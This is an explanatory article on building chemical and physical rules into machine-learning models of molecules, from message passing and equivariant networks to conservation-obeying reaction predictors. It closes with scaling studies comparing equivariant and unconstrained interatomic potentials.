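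Replacing a SMILES string or a graph with descriptors is a better test of step 3. A DFT calculation starts from the molecule's structure, so in principle a learner given the structure could compute the same descriptors. Supplying them makes some rules easier to learn than others, which is what an inductive bias does. In this comparison, the evidence favours expert descriptors when there are at most a few hundred examples and the descriptors suit the property. With more data the advantage often disappears, and poorly chosen descriptors can make predictions worse.

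A failure is also hard to interpret. When the descriptors made no difference for the fluorination reactions, Żurański and colleagues could not tell whether the descriptors lacked the relevant chemistry or the algorithm could not find it in the available data. The result is evidence against using those descriptors with that amount of data, but better descriptors might still help.

Evidence that chemical knowledge improves a model does not show where that knowledge should go. In the ChemBERTa comparison, both versions received the same strings and had the same type of architecture. Using the chemists' descriptors as pretraining targets improved the model, and a user of the finished model never has to compute them.

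## Experiments on chemical and physical rules built into the model

A designer can also build a law into the model itself, through its architecture or its loss. The model may then make smaller errors on average, and it may become unable to give answers that the law rules out, such as a reaction in which a carbon atom disappears.

The no-free-lunch theorems compare learners only by their average error on unseen cases, so an impossible answer counts the same as any other wrong answer. A model can have either accuracy or physical consistency without the other. For example, a model that always predicts "no reaction" conserves every atom but is useless, while a model that is right 99% of the time may, in the other 1%, predict products containing atoms that were not in the reactants.

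### One step of message passing

Most networks for molecular graphs work by *message passing*. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In each round, every atom receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages together, and uses the sum to update its own numbers. If h is an atom's numbers and e describes a bond, one round for atom v is

new h(v) = UPDATE( h(v), Σ MESSAGE(h(u), h(v), e(u,v)) ),

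where the sum runs over the neighbours u. The network learns the functions MESSAGE and UPDATE from data.

Acetone has a central carbon with single bonds to two other carbons and a double bond to an oxygen. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the hydrogens and describes each atom only by its atomic number, 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen. Each message is the sending atom's number times the bond order, and each atom's number increases by a tenth of the sum of the messages it receives.

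- The central carbon receives 6, 6 and 16, which add up to 28, so its number becomes 8.8.
- Each outer carbon receives 6, so its number becomes 6.6.
- The oxygen receives 12, so its number becomes 9.2.

A computer file lists the atoms in an arbitrary order. If the oxygen comes first, the central carbon receives the messages 16, 6 and 6, which still add up to 28. If the network instead multiplied the first message by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, it would get 46 with the oxygen first and 66 with it last. To predict a property of the whole molecule, the network combines the values of all the atoms in a way that also ignores their order, for example by taking their mean, which is 7.8 here.

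Real networks use longer lists and more rounds. GEM, the main network tested in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, uses a list of 32 numbers for each atom and eight rounds, so information can travel up to eight bonds.

The rule built in here is that the numbering of atoms is arbitrary. This involves almost no chemistry, but Bigi and colleagues mention early interatomic potentials that had to learn it from randomly reordered copies of the training structures.

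### Vectors that rotate with the molecule

The distances between atoms do not change when a molecule rotates, so a network that uses only distances always predicts the same energy for every orientation. But an atom's distances to its neighbours do not include the angles between those neighbours. In water, the oxygen would receive the same two messages from the hydrogens if the molecule were straight instead of bent.

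An equivariant layer keeps this information by giving each atom vectors as well as ordinary numbers. For each neighbour, it multiplies the unit vector pointing from the atom to that neighbour by a learned weight, then adds up the results. The weight may depend only on quantities that rotation does not change, such as the distance between the two atoms and which elements they are.

Suppose the neighbours lie in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights 2 and 1. The weighted sum is (2, 1). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the directions are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the weighted sum is (−1, 2), which is (2, 1) rotated by the same quarter turn.

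All later operations must preserve this property. The layer can add vectors or multiply a vector by an invariant number, but it cannot apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately. For example, rotating (2, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2). ReLU leaves the first vector unchanged but turns the second into (0, 2), which is not a rotated copy of (2, 1).

The length of a vector is invariant, so the network can use it to predict an energy. With both weights equal to 1, the squared length of the oxygen's vector in water is 2 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the bonds. The squared length is about 1.5 at the real angle of 104.5° and 0 for a straight molecule.

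The vectors from an atom to its neighbours can cancel when the neighbours are arranged symmetrically around it. They sum to zero for four identical neighbours at the corners of either a square or a tetrahedron, so the sum cannot distinguish the two shapes. Many equivariant networks therefore also carry more complex quantities that record, for instance, whether an atom's neighbours lie in a plane.

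### NequIP and what has changed since

The best-known evidence that such layers reduce the need for training data comes from NequIP, an interatomic potential that Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues described in 2022 in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*. Trained on 133 structures of water and ice, it had lower force errors than DeePMD, an earlier potential trained on 133,500.

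The two potentials differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show how much of the saving came from equivariance. In a more informative experiment, Batzner and colleagues trained versions of NequIP on up to 1,000 water structures and varied the kinds of quantity that each atom could carry. Versions with vectors had lower force errors than a version with only ordinary numbers, and their errors fell faster as the training set grew.

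The versions with and without vectors both obey rotation symmetry exactly, since neither one's predicted energy can change under rotation. The experiment therefore compares two ways of building in the same law, and the version with vectors, which passes on more information, had the lower average error. People often cite this result as evidence for building in rotation symmetry, but the experiment does not compare models with the symmetry to models without it, as the theorems on the benefits of symmetry do.

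The result influenced practice. In *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, Mroz, Basford and colleagues (2025) still describe equivariant inputs as the favoured way to train robust potentials on less data.

But training sets have since grown to millions of structures. In 2026 Bigi and colleagues found that potentials with no built-in rotation symmetry can match or beat equivariant ones in accuracy and speed when trained on large datasets, although they often need more passes through the data.

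Such a model can still give slightly different energies for two orientations of the same molecule, which is physically impossible. The error is often harmless, and the quantum-mechanical programs that produce the training data make similar errors because many of them use a grid of points fixed in space. In a simulation, randomly rotating the structure at every step before evaluating the model prevents these errors from building up in one direction. Crystals need more care because the model may produce a slightly distorted structure, and software with strict thresholds will then fail to detect the crystal's symmetry.

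### Forces that do not conserve energy

Rotation symmetry is easier to do without than energy conservation. Bigi and colleagues report that a model that outputs forces directly, instead of differentiating an energy, is two to three times faster and uses less memory. But its forces may not be consistent with any energy function.

If a model's predicted forces are not derived from a single potential energy function, an atom can return to its starting point with more energy than it had. Suppose the predicted force on an atom has an error of 0.01 electronvolts (eV) per ångström (Å), and the error always points in the direction of travel as the atom moves around a circle of radius 0.1 Å. Each lap is 0.63 Å long, so the atom gains 0.0063 eV per lap. Atoms in molecules vibrate roughly ten trillion times a second. At one lap per vibration, the atom gains 0.063 eV in a trillionth of a second, more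 than twice the typical thermal energy at room temperature (0.026 eV).

Real errors do not line up this neatly. But a force that comes from an energy function cannot add or remove net energy over a full lap, even if its errors are just as large, because the gains and losses cancel. Two models with the same average force error can therefore behave very differently in a simulation.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compares two versions of the same architecture trained on one set of water structures, one predicting forces directly and the other deriving them from a predicted energy. In simulations where the total energy should have stayed constant, the direct forces caused runaway heating. They also caused problems in geometry optimisation, which moves atoms along the forces until they reach a stable arrangement. Without an underlying energy to decrease, this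 search may never settle.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti found that thermostats, algorithms that remove excess heat during the simulation, were an inadequate remedy. A weak thermostat may not remove heat fast enough, and a strong one disturbs the motion that chemists want to measure.

One of two other remedies that worked was to train a model to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then fine-tune it with forces derived from its predicted energy. The finished model conserves energy but loses the speed advantage in simulations.

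The other is *multiple time stepping*, which uses direct forces for most steps and avoids the runaway heating by correcting them with energy-derived forces at regular intervals. Suppose a direct evaluation takes one unit of time and an energy-derived one takes 2.5. Eight steps with energy-derived forces take 20 units, while eight direct steps and one correction take 10.5, so the simulation runs almost twice as fast.

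Greater accuracy also reduces the problem. Bigi and colleagues point out that the true forces conserve energy, so a model can violate conservation only to the extent that its forces are wrong. In geometry optimisation, accurate direct-force models have almost no qualitative drawbacks, though inaccurate ones struggle to converge. Calculations of crystal vibrations need only simple corrections. The user subtracts any net force on the whole structure, and most programs already make the table of force changes symmetric. Small errors matter more in long simulations, because they can accumulate over millions of steps.

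### Predicting reactions by moving electrons

Atoms and electrons are easier to keep track of because they can be counted. Many reaction predictors write the products as SMILES strings, one character at a time, and nothing stops them from adding or losing an atom. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) introduces FlowER, a model that cannot add or lose atoms.

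FlowER represents the reacting molecules as a *bond-electron matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each atom. Each diagonal entry is the number of unshared electrons on an atom, and every other entry is the number of bonds between two atoms. A bond contains two electrons and is counted twice, once in each atom's row, so the entries add up to the total number of outer electrons.

For example, hydroxide takes a hydrogen from hydrogen chloride to give water and chloride. The bond to hydroxide's own hydrogen does not change and can be left out:

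| Entries | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared electrons on oxygen | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Oxygen–hydrogen bond, both entries | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Hydrogen–chlorine bond, both entries | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Unshared electrons on chlorine | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 0 |

FlowER predicts only changes to the table, and its design forces them to add up to zero. The list of atoms is fixed, so atoms cannot appear or vanish. In training, the network receives mixtures of the tables before and after a reaction step, with random noise that also adds up to zero, and learns to predict the difference between the two tables. To make a prediction, it starts from the reactants and moves fractions of electrons in many small steps. A final procedure rounds the entries to whole numbers without changing their total. Ordinary rounding can change the total. For example, it turns 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2, which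 add up to 4, into three 1s.

The starting noise differs from run to run, so repeated runs can give different products. FlowER ranks them by how often they occur.

Chemical knowledge also entered through the training data. Patents record only the starting materials and products, so chemists wrote 1,220 templates for individual steps, and Joung and colleagues used these to fill in about 1.4 million steps. They compared FlowER with Graph2SMILES, a model that writes products as text, both in its usual form and with every hydrogen written out:

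| Measure | FlowER | Graph2SMILES | Graph2SMILES with hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid structures | about 95% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| All atoms except hydrogen conserved | 100% | 31.4% | 30.1% |
| All atoms and electrons conserved | 100% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Whole pathway correct at first guess | 88.8% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

FlowER eliminated one kind of impossible output, but its first prediction was slightly less accurate. It outperformed both versions of Graph2SMILES when each model could keep two or more candidates at every step. FlowER can still produce other impossible structures, such as an oxygen with four bonds, because it learns from data how many bonds each element usually forms.

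The text model predicted 92% of pathways correctly but conserved atoms and electrons in only 14.3% of its predictions. Most of the violations must be among its lower-ranked predictions, because a pathway is correct only if every step is correct, and a correct step conserves both. On familiar reactions, a chemist who looked only at the top prediction would rarely see a violation, but Joung and colleagues say that violations are particularly common for reactions unlike the training data.

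MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions* (2025) says the physical constraints greatly improved both accuracy and reliability. Connor Coley, who led the work, makes a more careful claim in the same article. He describes a "massive increase in validity and conservation" but says accuracy roughly matches that of earlier models.

FlowER's clearest gain in average accuracy came with very little data. After only 500 training steps, its top prediction was right about 35% of the time, while Graph2SMILES was almost never right. The no-free-lunch argument concerns this benefit, but the experiment does not show that conservation caused it. Graph2SMILES also had to learn to write SMILES and to copy the parts of a molecule that do not react, whereas FlowER starts with the reactants and changes only a few entries.

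FlowER also learned new types of reaction from few examples. Joung and colleagues tested it on 12 types missing from its training data, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to over 90%. After fine-tuning on 32 reactions of a type, it predicted more than 80% of pathways correctly for 11 of the 12 types. The exception was transamidation, in which an amine replaces part of an amide. Amines and amides had often appeared together in the original training data without reacting, so the model had learned the wrong bias for this case.

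A balanced prediction can easily be wrong. In a quick search on 22,000 patent reactions that standard software could not classify, FlowER found the recorded product for 351, or 1.6%.

Conservation also lets chemists compare the calculated energies of the intermediates on a predicted pathway, which they can do only if every stage contains the same atoms. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit. For one reaction with two products, such calculations on FlowER's pathways favoured the product that experiments had found in larger amounts. Graph2SMILES reached only one of the products, by a route that did not conserve atoms.

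Later models have used the same idea. *EZSolver* keeps FlowER's bond-electron matrix and fine-tunes the model on a limited set of enzyme reactions. *Flow Matching for Reaction Pathway Generation* reports competitive accuracy with no violations of mass or electron balance.

### Checking the balance afterwards

A text model can also guarantee conservation with a filter. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* (Miller, Dashuta and colleagues, 2025) tested Chemformer, another model that writes products as SMILES. On FlowER's own test set, Chemformer's first five guesses included the right product 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.13% for a larger version of FlowER. With enough data, a text model matched FlowER's accuracy without built-in conservation.

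For their own system, Miller and colleagues combined five copies of Chemformer and checked each predicted product for balance. If the atoms or charges did not balance, they replaced the product with the best suggestion from a second model, which can only move electrons between atoms in ways that chemists recognise. These are the results on about 1,300 hand-checked reaction steps:

| Model | Right product first | Right product in first ten |
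|---|---|---|
| Electron-moving model | 57.0% | 84.1% |
| One Chemformer | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Five Chemformers | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Five Chemformers with filter and replacement | 81.7% | 95.1% |

The electron-moving model has the most chemistry built in and was by far the least accurate on the first guess. But when its predictions replaced unbalanced products, accuracy across the longer list of guesses rose by 3.6 points. First-guess accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that impossible products rarely caused the first guess to be wrong.

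A balanced reaction can still be implausible. Miller and colleagues looked for a sequence of electron movements for each of the 2,858 predictions that passed the filter, and found one for only 69%.

### Rules from pairs of similar molecules

Many rules that chemists use are only tendencies. For example, making the same substitution in different molecules usually changes their solubility by a similar amount. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* introduces MolRuleLoss, a method that puts such rules into the training loss.

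The method finds pairs of training molecules that differ in only one piece. Molecules with a phenyl ring, for instance, have a logP about 0.82 lower on average than the same molecules with a cyclohexyl ring. Let n(A) and n(B) be the numbers of pieces A and B in a molecule, ŷ the predicted property, and Δ the average difference between molecules with A and molecules with B. The rule is then

∂ŷ/∂n(A) − ∂ŷ/∂n(B) = Δ,

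and the loss is

prediction error + λ × violation of the rules,

where λ is usually 0.3. The model can also learn a correction to Δ for each molecule, since the effect of a piece depends on what surrounds it.

This bias is soft and rules out no outputs, so any benefit has to be a lower average error, as in these tests with GEM:

| Property | Error without rules | Error with rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
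| logP | 0.660 | 0.587 | 11% |
| Solubility in water | 0.798 | 0.777 | 3% |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 1.877 | 1.252 | 33% |

A version of GEM with the same number of parameters but no rules had a logP error of 0.658, almost the same as the original, so the improvement did not come from the extra parameters. The quality of the rules also mattered. When the method also accepted rules whose effects varied widely between molecules, the error rose to 0.734, which is worse than using no rules.

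On melting points, the rules reduced the error by 7% with 5,000 training molecules and by 2% with 100,000. With 100,000 molecules, the error without rules was already down to 38 °C. Repeated measurements of the same compound in this dataset differ with a standard deviation of about 35 °C, so any model had little room to improve.

With only 500 training molecules, the 44 rules found in those molecules reduced the error by 4%, and 175 rules from the set of 100,000 reduced it by 9%. The larger reduction comes partly from more data, because those 175 rules summarise measurements the model was not trained on.

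Even with the rules, errors stayed very high for values outside the range of the training data, unless the rules were exact. In one test, GEM was trained on compounds that melt below 231 °C and then predicted the melting points of compounds that melt above that temperature. The rules reduced the error from 99 °C to 93 °C, which is still far too large to be useful.

The published version of the molecular-weight test gave a very different result. GEM trained on molecules of up to 600 daltons and predicted the weights of molecules between 600 and 700. Its typical error was 29.5 daltons without rules, slightly worse than always guessing the average weight of the test molecules, and 0.007 daltons with them. A molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its atoms, and the 66 rules gave the exact differences between the weights of the elements, so they supplied nearly the whole formula. When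 the researchers added random errors to the atomic weights, the model's error grew almost in proportion.

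## Scaling experiments on built-in symmetry

In the experiments so far, chemical knowledge usually helped most when data were scarce. But some training sets for interatomic potentials now contain more than 100 million structures, which may be enough for a model to learn rotation symmetry by itself. To find out whether building it in still helps, researchers measure how fast error falls as data and computing power grow.

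### Power laws and their exponents

In many machine-learning tasks, error falls roughly as a *power law*. If C is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training, then

error = F / C^γ,

where F and γ are constants fitted to experiments. The power γ is the *scaling exponent*. If γ is 0.5, 100 times more compute divides the error by 100^0.5 = 10. If γ is 0.25, it divides the error by only about 3.2. Similar laws, with their own exponents, relate error to the number of training examples or parameters.

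A built-in symmetry could change either constant. A lower F divides the error by the same factor at every compute budget. With γ = 0.25, halving F reduces the error as much as using 16 times the compute. A higher γ is better still, because its advantage grows with compute. But if the unconstrained model has the higher γ, it will match the symmetric model given enough compute. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the common view is that architecture affects only F.

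### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two transformers on a simulated physics problem. Between 3 and 10 rigid objects fall and collide, and the model predicts their positions at one moment from their positions at two others. One model was an ordinary transformer, and the other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Because the two have similar designs, comparing them is a cleaner test of symmetry than comparing unrelated architectures.

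The experiment compared equivariant and ordinary transformers of several sizes, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. At every budget, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one. Error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.236 for the equivariant model and 0.268 for the ordinary one, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Extrapolated, the two fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but the intervals overlap too much to show whether they ever would.

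By the same fits, the ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as many operations to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations. The equivariant model's advantage in training time may be much smaller, because these are theoretical counts and two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer used the hardware particularly inefficiently because it splits its work into many small operations.

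In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the amount of training data. With little data, the equivariant model's lead was much larger. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set), with new random transformations in each. When there was enough data for every example to be new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation therefore made up for missing data but did not remove the equivariant model's advantage in compute.

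The best way to use extra compute also differs between the two models. According to the fits, 100 times more compute is best spent making the ordinary transformer about 4 times larger and training it on 26 times as many examples, but making the equivariant one 23 times larger and training it on 4 times as many. A comparison at a single model size could therefore favour either one.

### Four potentials and 34 million molecules

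Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran a similar test on interatomic potentials, and their results favour symmetry more strongly. They trained four architectures on 34 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations, using each molecule once per model. Their error measure combines errors in predicted energies and forces.

| Architecture | Geometric information it uses | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Fall in error with 100 times more compute |
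|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions of atoms | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.9-fold |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 2.2-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 3.2-fold |
| eSEN | Vectors and more complex equivariant quantities | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 6.4-fold |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded exponents, with 100^0.142 equal to about 1.9 and 100^0.403 to about 6.4. If the unconstrained model and eSEN started with the same error and each received 100 times more compute, the unconstrained model would end with 3.3 times the error of eSEN. Halving the error takes about 130 times more compute for the unconstrained model and 5.6 times more for eSEN.

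The exponents are consistent with one another. For a model with N parameters trained on D atoms, the fitted law is

error = A / N^α + B / D^β.

Compute is proportional to N × D, and dividing it optimally between the two gives γ = αβ / (α + β). For eSEN this is 0.82 × 0.75 / 1.57 = 0.39, close to the 0.40 measured directly. Because α and β are nearly equal in all four architectures, model and dataset should grow at the same rate, about tenfold each for 100 times more compute. This differs from the rigid-body result.

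Equivariant operations often run slowly on graphics processors (GPUs), so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in GPU-hours. Error still fell faster for the more complex equivariant architectures.

They conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover, but most of the difference in exponents seems to come from how the architectures represent geometry, as in the earlier experiment with NequIP. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. The unconstrained model's exponent is 0.14, only 0.03 below EGNN's. Within eSEN, allowing more complex geometric quantities raised the exponent even though the symmetry stayed the same.

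Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that symmetry in the usual sense cannot easily explain such large differences. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three dimensions. They call for a theory to explain the effect.

#### Other ways to teach the symmetry

They also trained the unconstrained model with a symmetry loss, which penalised errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, but the compute exponent did not change. Each molecule required six times as much computation, so the error at a given compute budget was about 1.3 times as high.

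The augmentation experiment used 1% of the molecules and 100 epochs of training. Without augmentation, the unconstrained model eventually overfitted and its error stopped following the power law. With randomly rotated copies, its exponent returned to 0.14, the same as with fresh data, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. Averaging the unconstrained model's predictions over several rotations at test time lowered F but did not change the exponent, and adding more rotations soon stopped helping.

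### A large model without rotation symmetry

Bigi and colleagues reached a different practical conclusion. They trained a 730-million-parameter potential called PET on three large collections of inorganic materials. PET has no built-in rotation symmetry, so it learned the symmetry from randomly rotated and inverted structures. They first trained it on direct forces, then fine-tuned it with energy-derived ones.

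They tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark in which a model predicts the structures of about 257,000 hypothetical crystals and whether each is stable. The benchmark also scores predictions of thermal conductivity. These are the results for PET and four other leading open models:

| Model | Accuracy on stability | F1 score | Thermal conductivity error | Geometry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
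| PET | 97.7% | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | 97.7% | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | 97.1% | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| MatRIS | 97.6% | 0.921 | 0.218 | 0.060 |
| SevenNet | 97.1% | 0.906 | 0.192 | 0.062 |

A model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the stable crystals and has few false positives. PET is about as good as eSEN at identifying stable crystals and has the lowest conductivity error.

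PET's results in the table are averages over a grid of rotations at test time. With a single orientation, its accuracy was 97.5% and its geometry error was 0.070, the highest of the five models. The conductivity error did not change. Averaging requires extra computation for each prediction.

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) shows that, for a simple network, training on all transformed copies and then averaging over them at test time is the same computation as building the symmetry in. Training on the copies without averaging at test time did not perform as well. The equivalence does not hold for networks such as NequIP, whose intermediate layers are also equivariant.

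#### Molecules and extra epochs

Bigi and colleagues also trained PET on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and small pieces of protein. They used 300 epochs, three times as many as for eSEN. They estimate that the total compute was similar, because each pass through PET takes less work. These are the average force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström:

| Test set | eSEN, small | PET, small | eSEN, large | PET, large |
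|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem molecules | 6.10 | 6.79 | 4.21 | 3.53 |
| Single small molecules | 1.85 | 2.23 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of small molecules | 2.77 | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Dipeptides | 3.04 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| Amino acids in water | 5.76 | 8.78 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Water | 3.88 | 6.11 | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| QMugs drug-like molecules | 5.70 | 6.71 | 3.78 | 2.91 |

The large version of PET had lower force errors than the large eSEN on five of the seven test sets, and lower energy errors on all seven. The small eSEN had lower force errors than the small PET on six. PET therefore gained more from the increase in size, the opposite of what one would expect from the exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. But two sizes are too few to estimate an exponent, and the two architectures may not have grown by the same factor.

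The extra training may be needed only once. When Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained PET on a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller, it reached half the error of a model trained from scratch in less than a twentieth of the epochs. They suggest a model that has already learned rotation symmetry does not have to learn it again.

#### Titanium

Small violations of symmetry can change the outcome of a calculation. At high temperatures, titanium atoms form a body-centred cubic crystal. This arrangement is unstable in a calculation that ignores temperature, but the crystal's symmetry makes the net force on every atom zero, so minimizing the energy with an equivariant model leaves the atoms in place. PET's small symmetry errors push the atoms out of this arrangement, and the crystal settles into a locally stable one close to face-centred cubic. Averaging over rotations delayed this change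 but did not prevent it.

This may help someone looking for stable materials. Someone who wants the properties of the original crystal can remove the force components that break its symmetry.

Most structures change much less. After PET optimised the benchmark's crystals, software recognised the original symmetry in 70% of them at a tolerance of 0.01 Å and in 88% at 0.1 Å. With directly predicted forces, the figures were 16% and 81%.

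### Equivariant models on the same materials

In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of NequIP on up to 113 million structures from the same three collections. The largest has 32 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as PET. It nearly matched PET, with a conductivity error of 0.129 and a geometry error of 0.060. Parameter counts are a poor guide to running time, though, because many of PET's parameters add very little computation.

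Better software has also made equivariant models faster. Kavanagh and colleagues report that training is now 5 to 10 times faster, and that their largest model runs about ten times as fast as an eSEN model with the same overall benchmark score. Bigi and colleagues had found that PET balanced accuracy and speed well, but they compared its speed with those of eSEN and the older equivariant model MACE.

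These experiments also show that the benefits of scale can shrink. Increasing NequIP from 0.6 to 6.8 million parameters cut its conductivity error from 0.855 to 0.163, but a further increase to 32 million cut it only to 0.129. Enlarging the training set from 10.5 to 113 million structures kept improving conductivity predictions but hardly improved stability predictions. Most of the added structures were distorted versions of materials already in the set, which provide more data about forces but no new combinations of elements.

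### Transformers without a molecular graph

PET still has a built-in rule for which atoms are close enough to interact. Two other projects dropped this rule and used transformers in which every atom can exchange information with every other atom in the molecule.

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, introduced TransIP, which learns rotation symmetry through an extra term in the loss. A transformer f turns a molecule m into a list of numbers, and a second network T learns how that list should change when the molecule rotates. For a random rotation R, the extra term is

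‖ f(Rm) − T(R, f(m)) ‖².

It is small when rotating the molecule first gives the same result as applying T afterwards. It differs from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's symmetry loss, which acted only on the final predictions.

After five epochs on one million molecules, TransIP had a force error of 255, compared with 600 for the same transformer with augmentation. With four million molecules, the force errors were 147 and 180, and the energy errors were almost equal. But TransIP used more compute per epoch, because its extra term requires running the transformer on two orientations of each molecule. As the augmented transformer grew, its force error rose from 180 to 485 at the largest size, probably because it was poorly tuned or had not trained for long enough.

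After 80 epochs on four million OMol25 molecules, the largest TransIP came close to the equivariant models on energy but not on forces:

| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, large | 1.60 | 14.70 |
| eSEN, small, energy-derived forces | 1.89 | 11.10 |
| eSEN, medium, direct forces | 1.32 | 6.78 |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 8.98 |

TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave TransIP the distances between atoms, so this version got some of the symmetry from its input.

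Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, fed atomic coordinates directly into a standard language-model architecture. They trained a billion-parameter version on four million molecules and compared it with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained with the same number of operations. They report that the transformer's accuracy was competitive on some measures, and that it trained and predicted faster despite having far more parameters, because hardware and software for transformers are well developed.

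The transformer learned rotation symmetry closely but not exactly. Kreiman and colleagues compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with its predictions for the original molecule, rotated by the same amount. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The model also learned to give nearby atoms the most weight. In its early layers, attention between atoms dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å, similar to the cutoffs that designers choose by hand.

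The transformer's directly predicted forces did not conserve energy in simulations, but after the same kind of fine-tuning as PET, the model conserved energy accurately in tests on five molecules.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the models they tested without built-in rotation symmetry are very different. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network, after finding ordinary transformers unstable to train on this task. PET uses a transformer to process each atom's neighbourhood. The exponent of 0.14 comes from the message-passing network and may not apply to PET.

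Tuning also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose each network's depth and training settings at about one million parameters, used published settings for eSEN, and then widened the networks until they filled the memory of one graphics processor. The unconstrained network worked best with few layers at that size, so it stayed shallow as they widened it. Bigi and colleagues spent much more effort improving one unconstrained design.

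The number of epochs explains less than it might seem to, because the unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had the same scaling exponent after 100 epochs with augmentation as after one pass over fresh data. Still, a single pass favours a model that does not have to learn the symmetry, and PET did need more passes.

A scaling exponent also depends on the lowest possible error that researchers assume. Suppose a model has an unavoidable error of 0.1, and 100 times more compute reduces the rest from 0.8 to 0.2. The total error then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A fit that assumes a minimum of zero gives an exponent of 0.24, although the removable part falls with an exponent of 0.30. Brehmer and colleagues set the minimum to zero, as did Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried fits with an adjustable minimum, which came out close to zero, so the assumption seems reasonable over the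 range they tested, though it could fail for larger models.

Flaws in a benchmark's data can set a minimum error for every model. In the materials datasets, the quantum-mechanical calculations apply a correction to some compounds of certain metals but not to others, so no model can learn a fully consistent rule. Leaving out compounds of first-row transition metals lowered NequIP's average energy error from 19.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. Kavanagh and colleagues found a similar pattern of errors across the elements in other models. A tie on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect a limit that all the models share.

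A benchmark result at one scale also doesn't show how fast a model improves, which is what the exponent describes. In the fits of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, GemNet-OC has a lower error than eSEN at 10¹⁵ operations (0.49 compared with 0.70), but eSEN overtakes it at about 12 times that budget. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in some recent experiments, where a form of built-in equivariance improved faster as data grew, but augmentation could give better accuracy when data were limited. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most with little data.

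*Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) observes that most scaling studies of potentials vary the number of structures without examining how researchers selected them or how the exponent depends on the task. NequIP's different gains on stability and conductivity show that the choice of test task can greatly affect the results.

None of these experiments compares PET and eSEN over many compute budgets with the same data and equal tuning. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons of built-in symmetry and augmentation. Until someone makes one for these two models, the evidence shows only that rotation symmetry saved compute in the most closely matched comparison, and that a well-designed unconstrained potential with enough data can reach the same accuracy.

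### What the unconstrained models still build in

The unconstrained models in these studies still have other symmetries and physical assumptions built in:

| Study | What the model without rotation symmetry still builds in |
|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | The order of the inputs is irrelevant; objects stay rigid; half of the attention stays within each object |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | The order of atoms is irrelevant; only relative positions matter |
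| Bigi and colleagues | The order of atoms is irrelevant; only relative positions matter; atoms interact directly only with neighbours; the final forces come from an energy |
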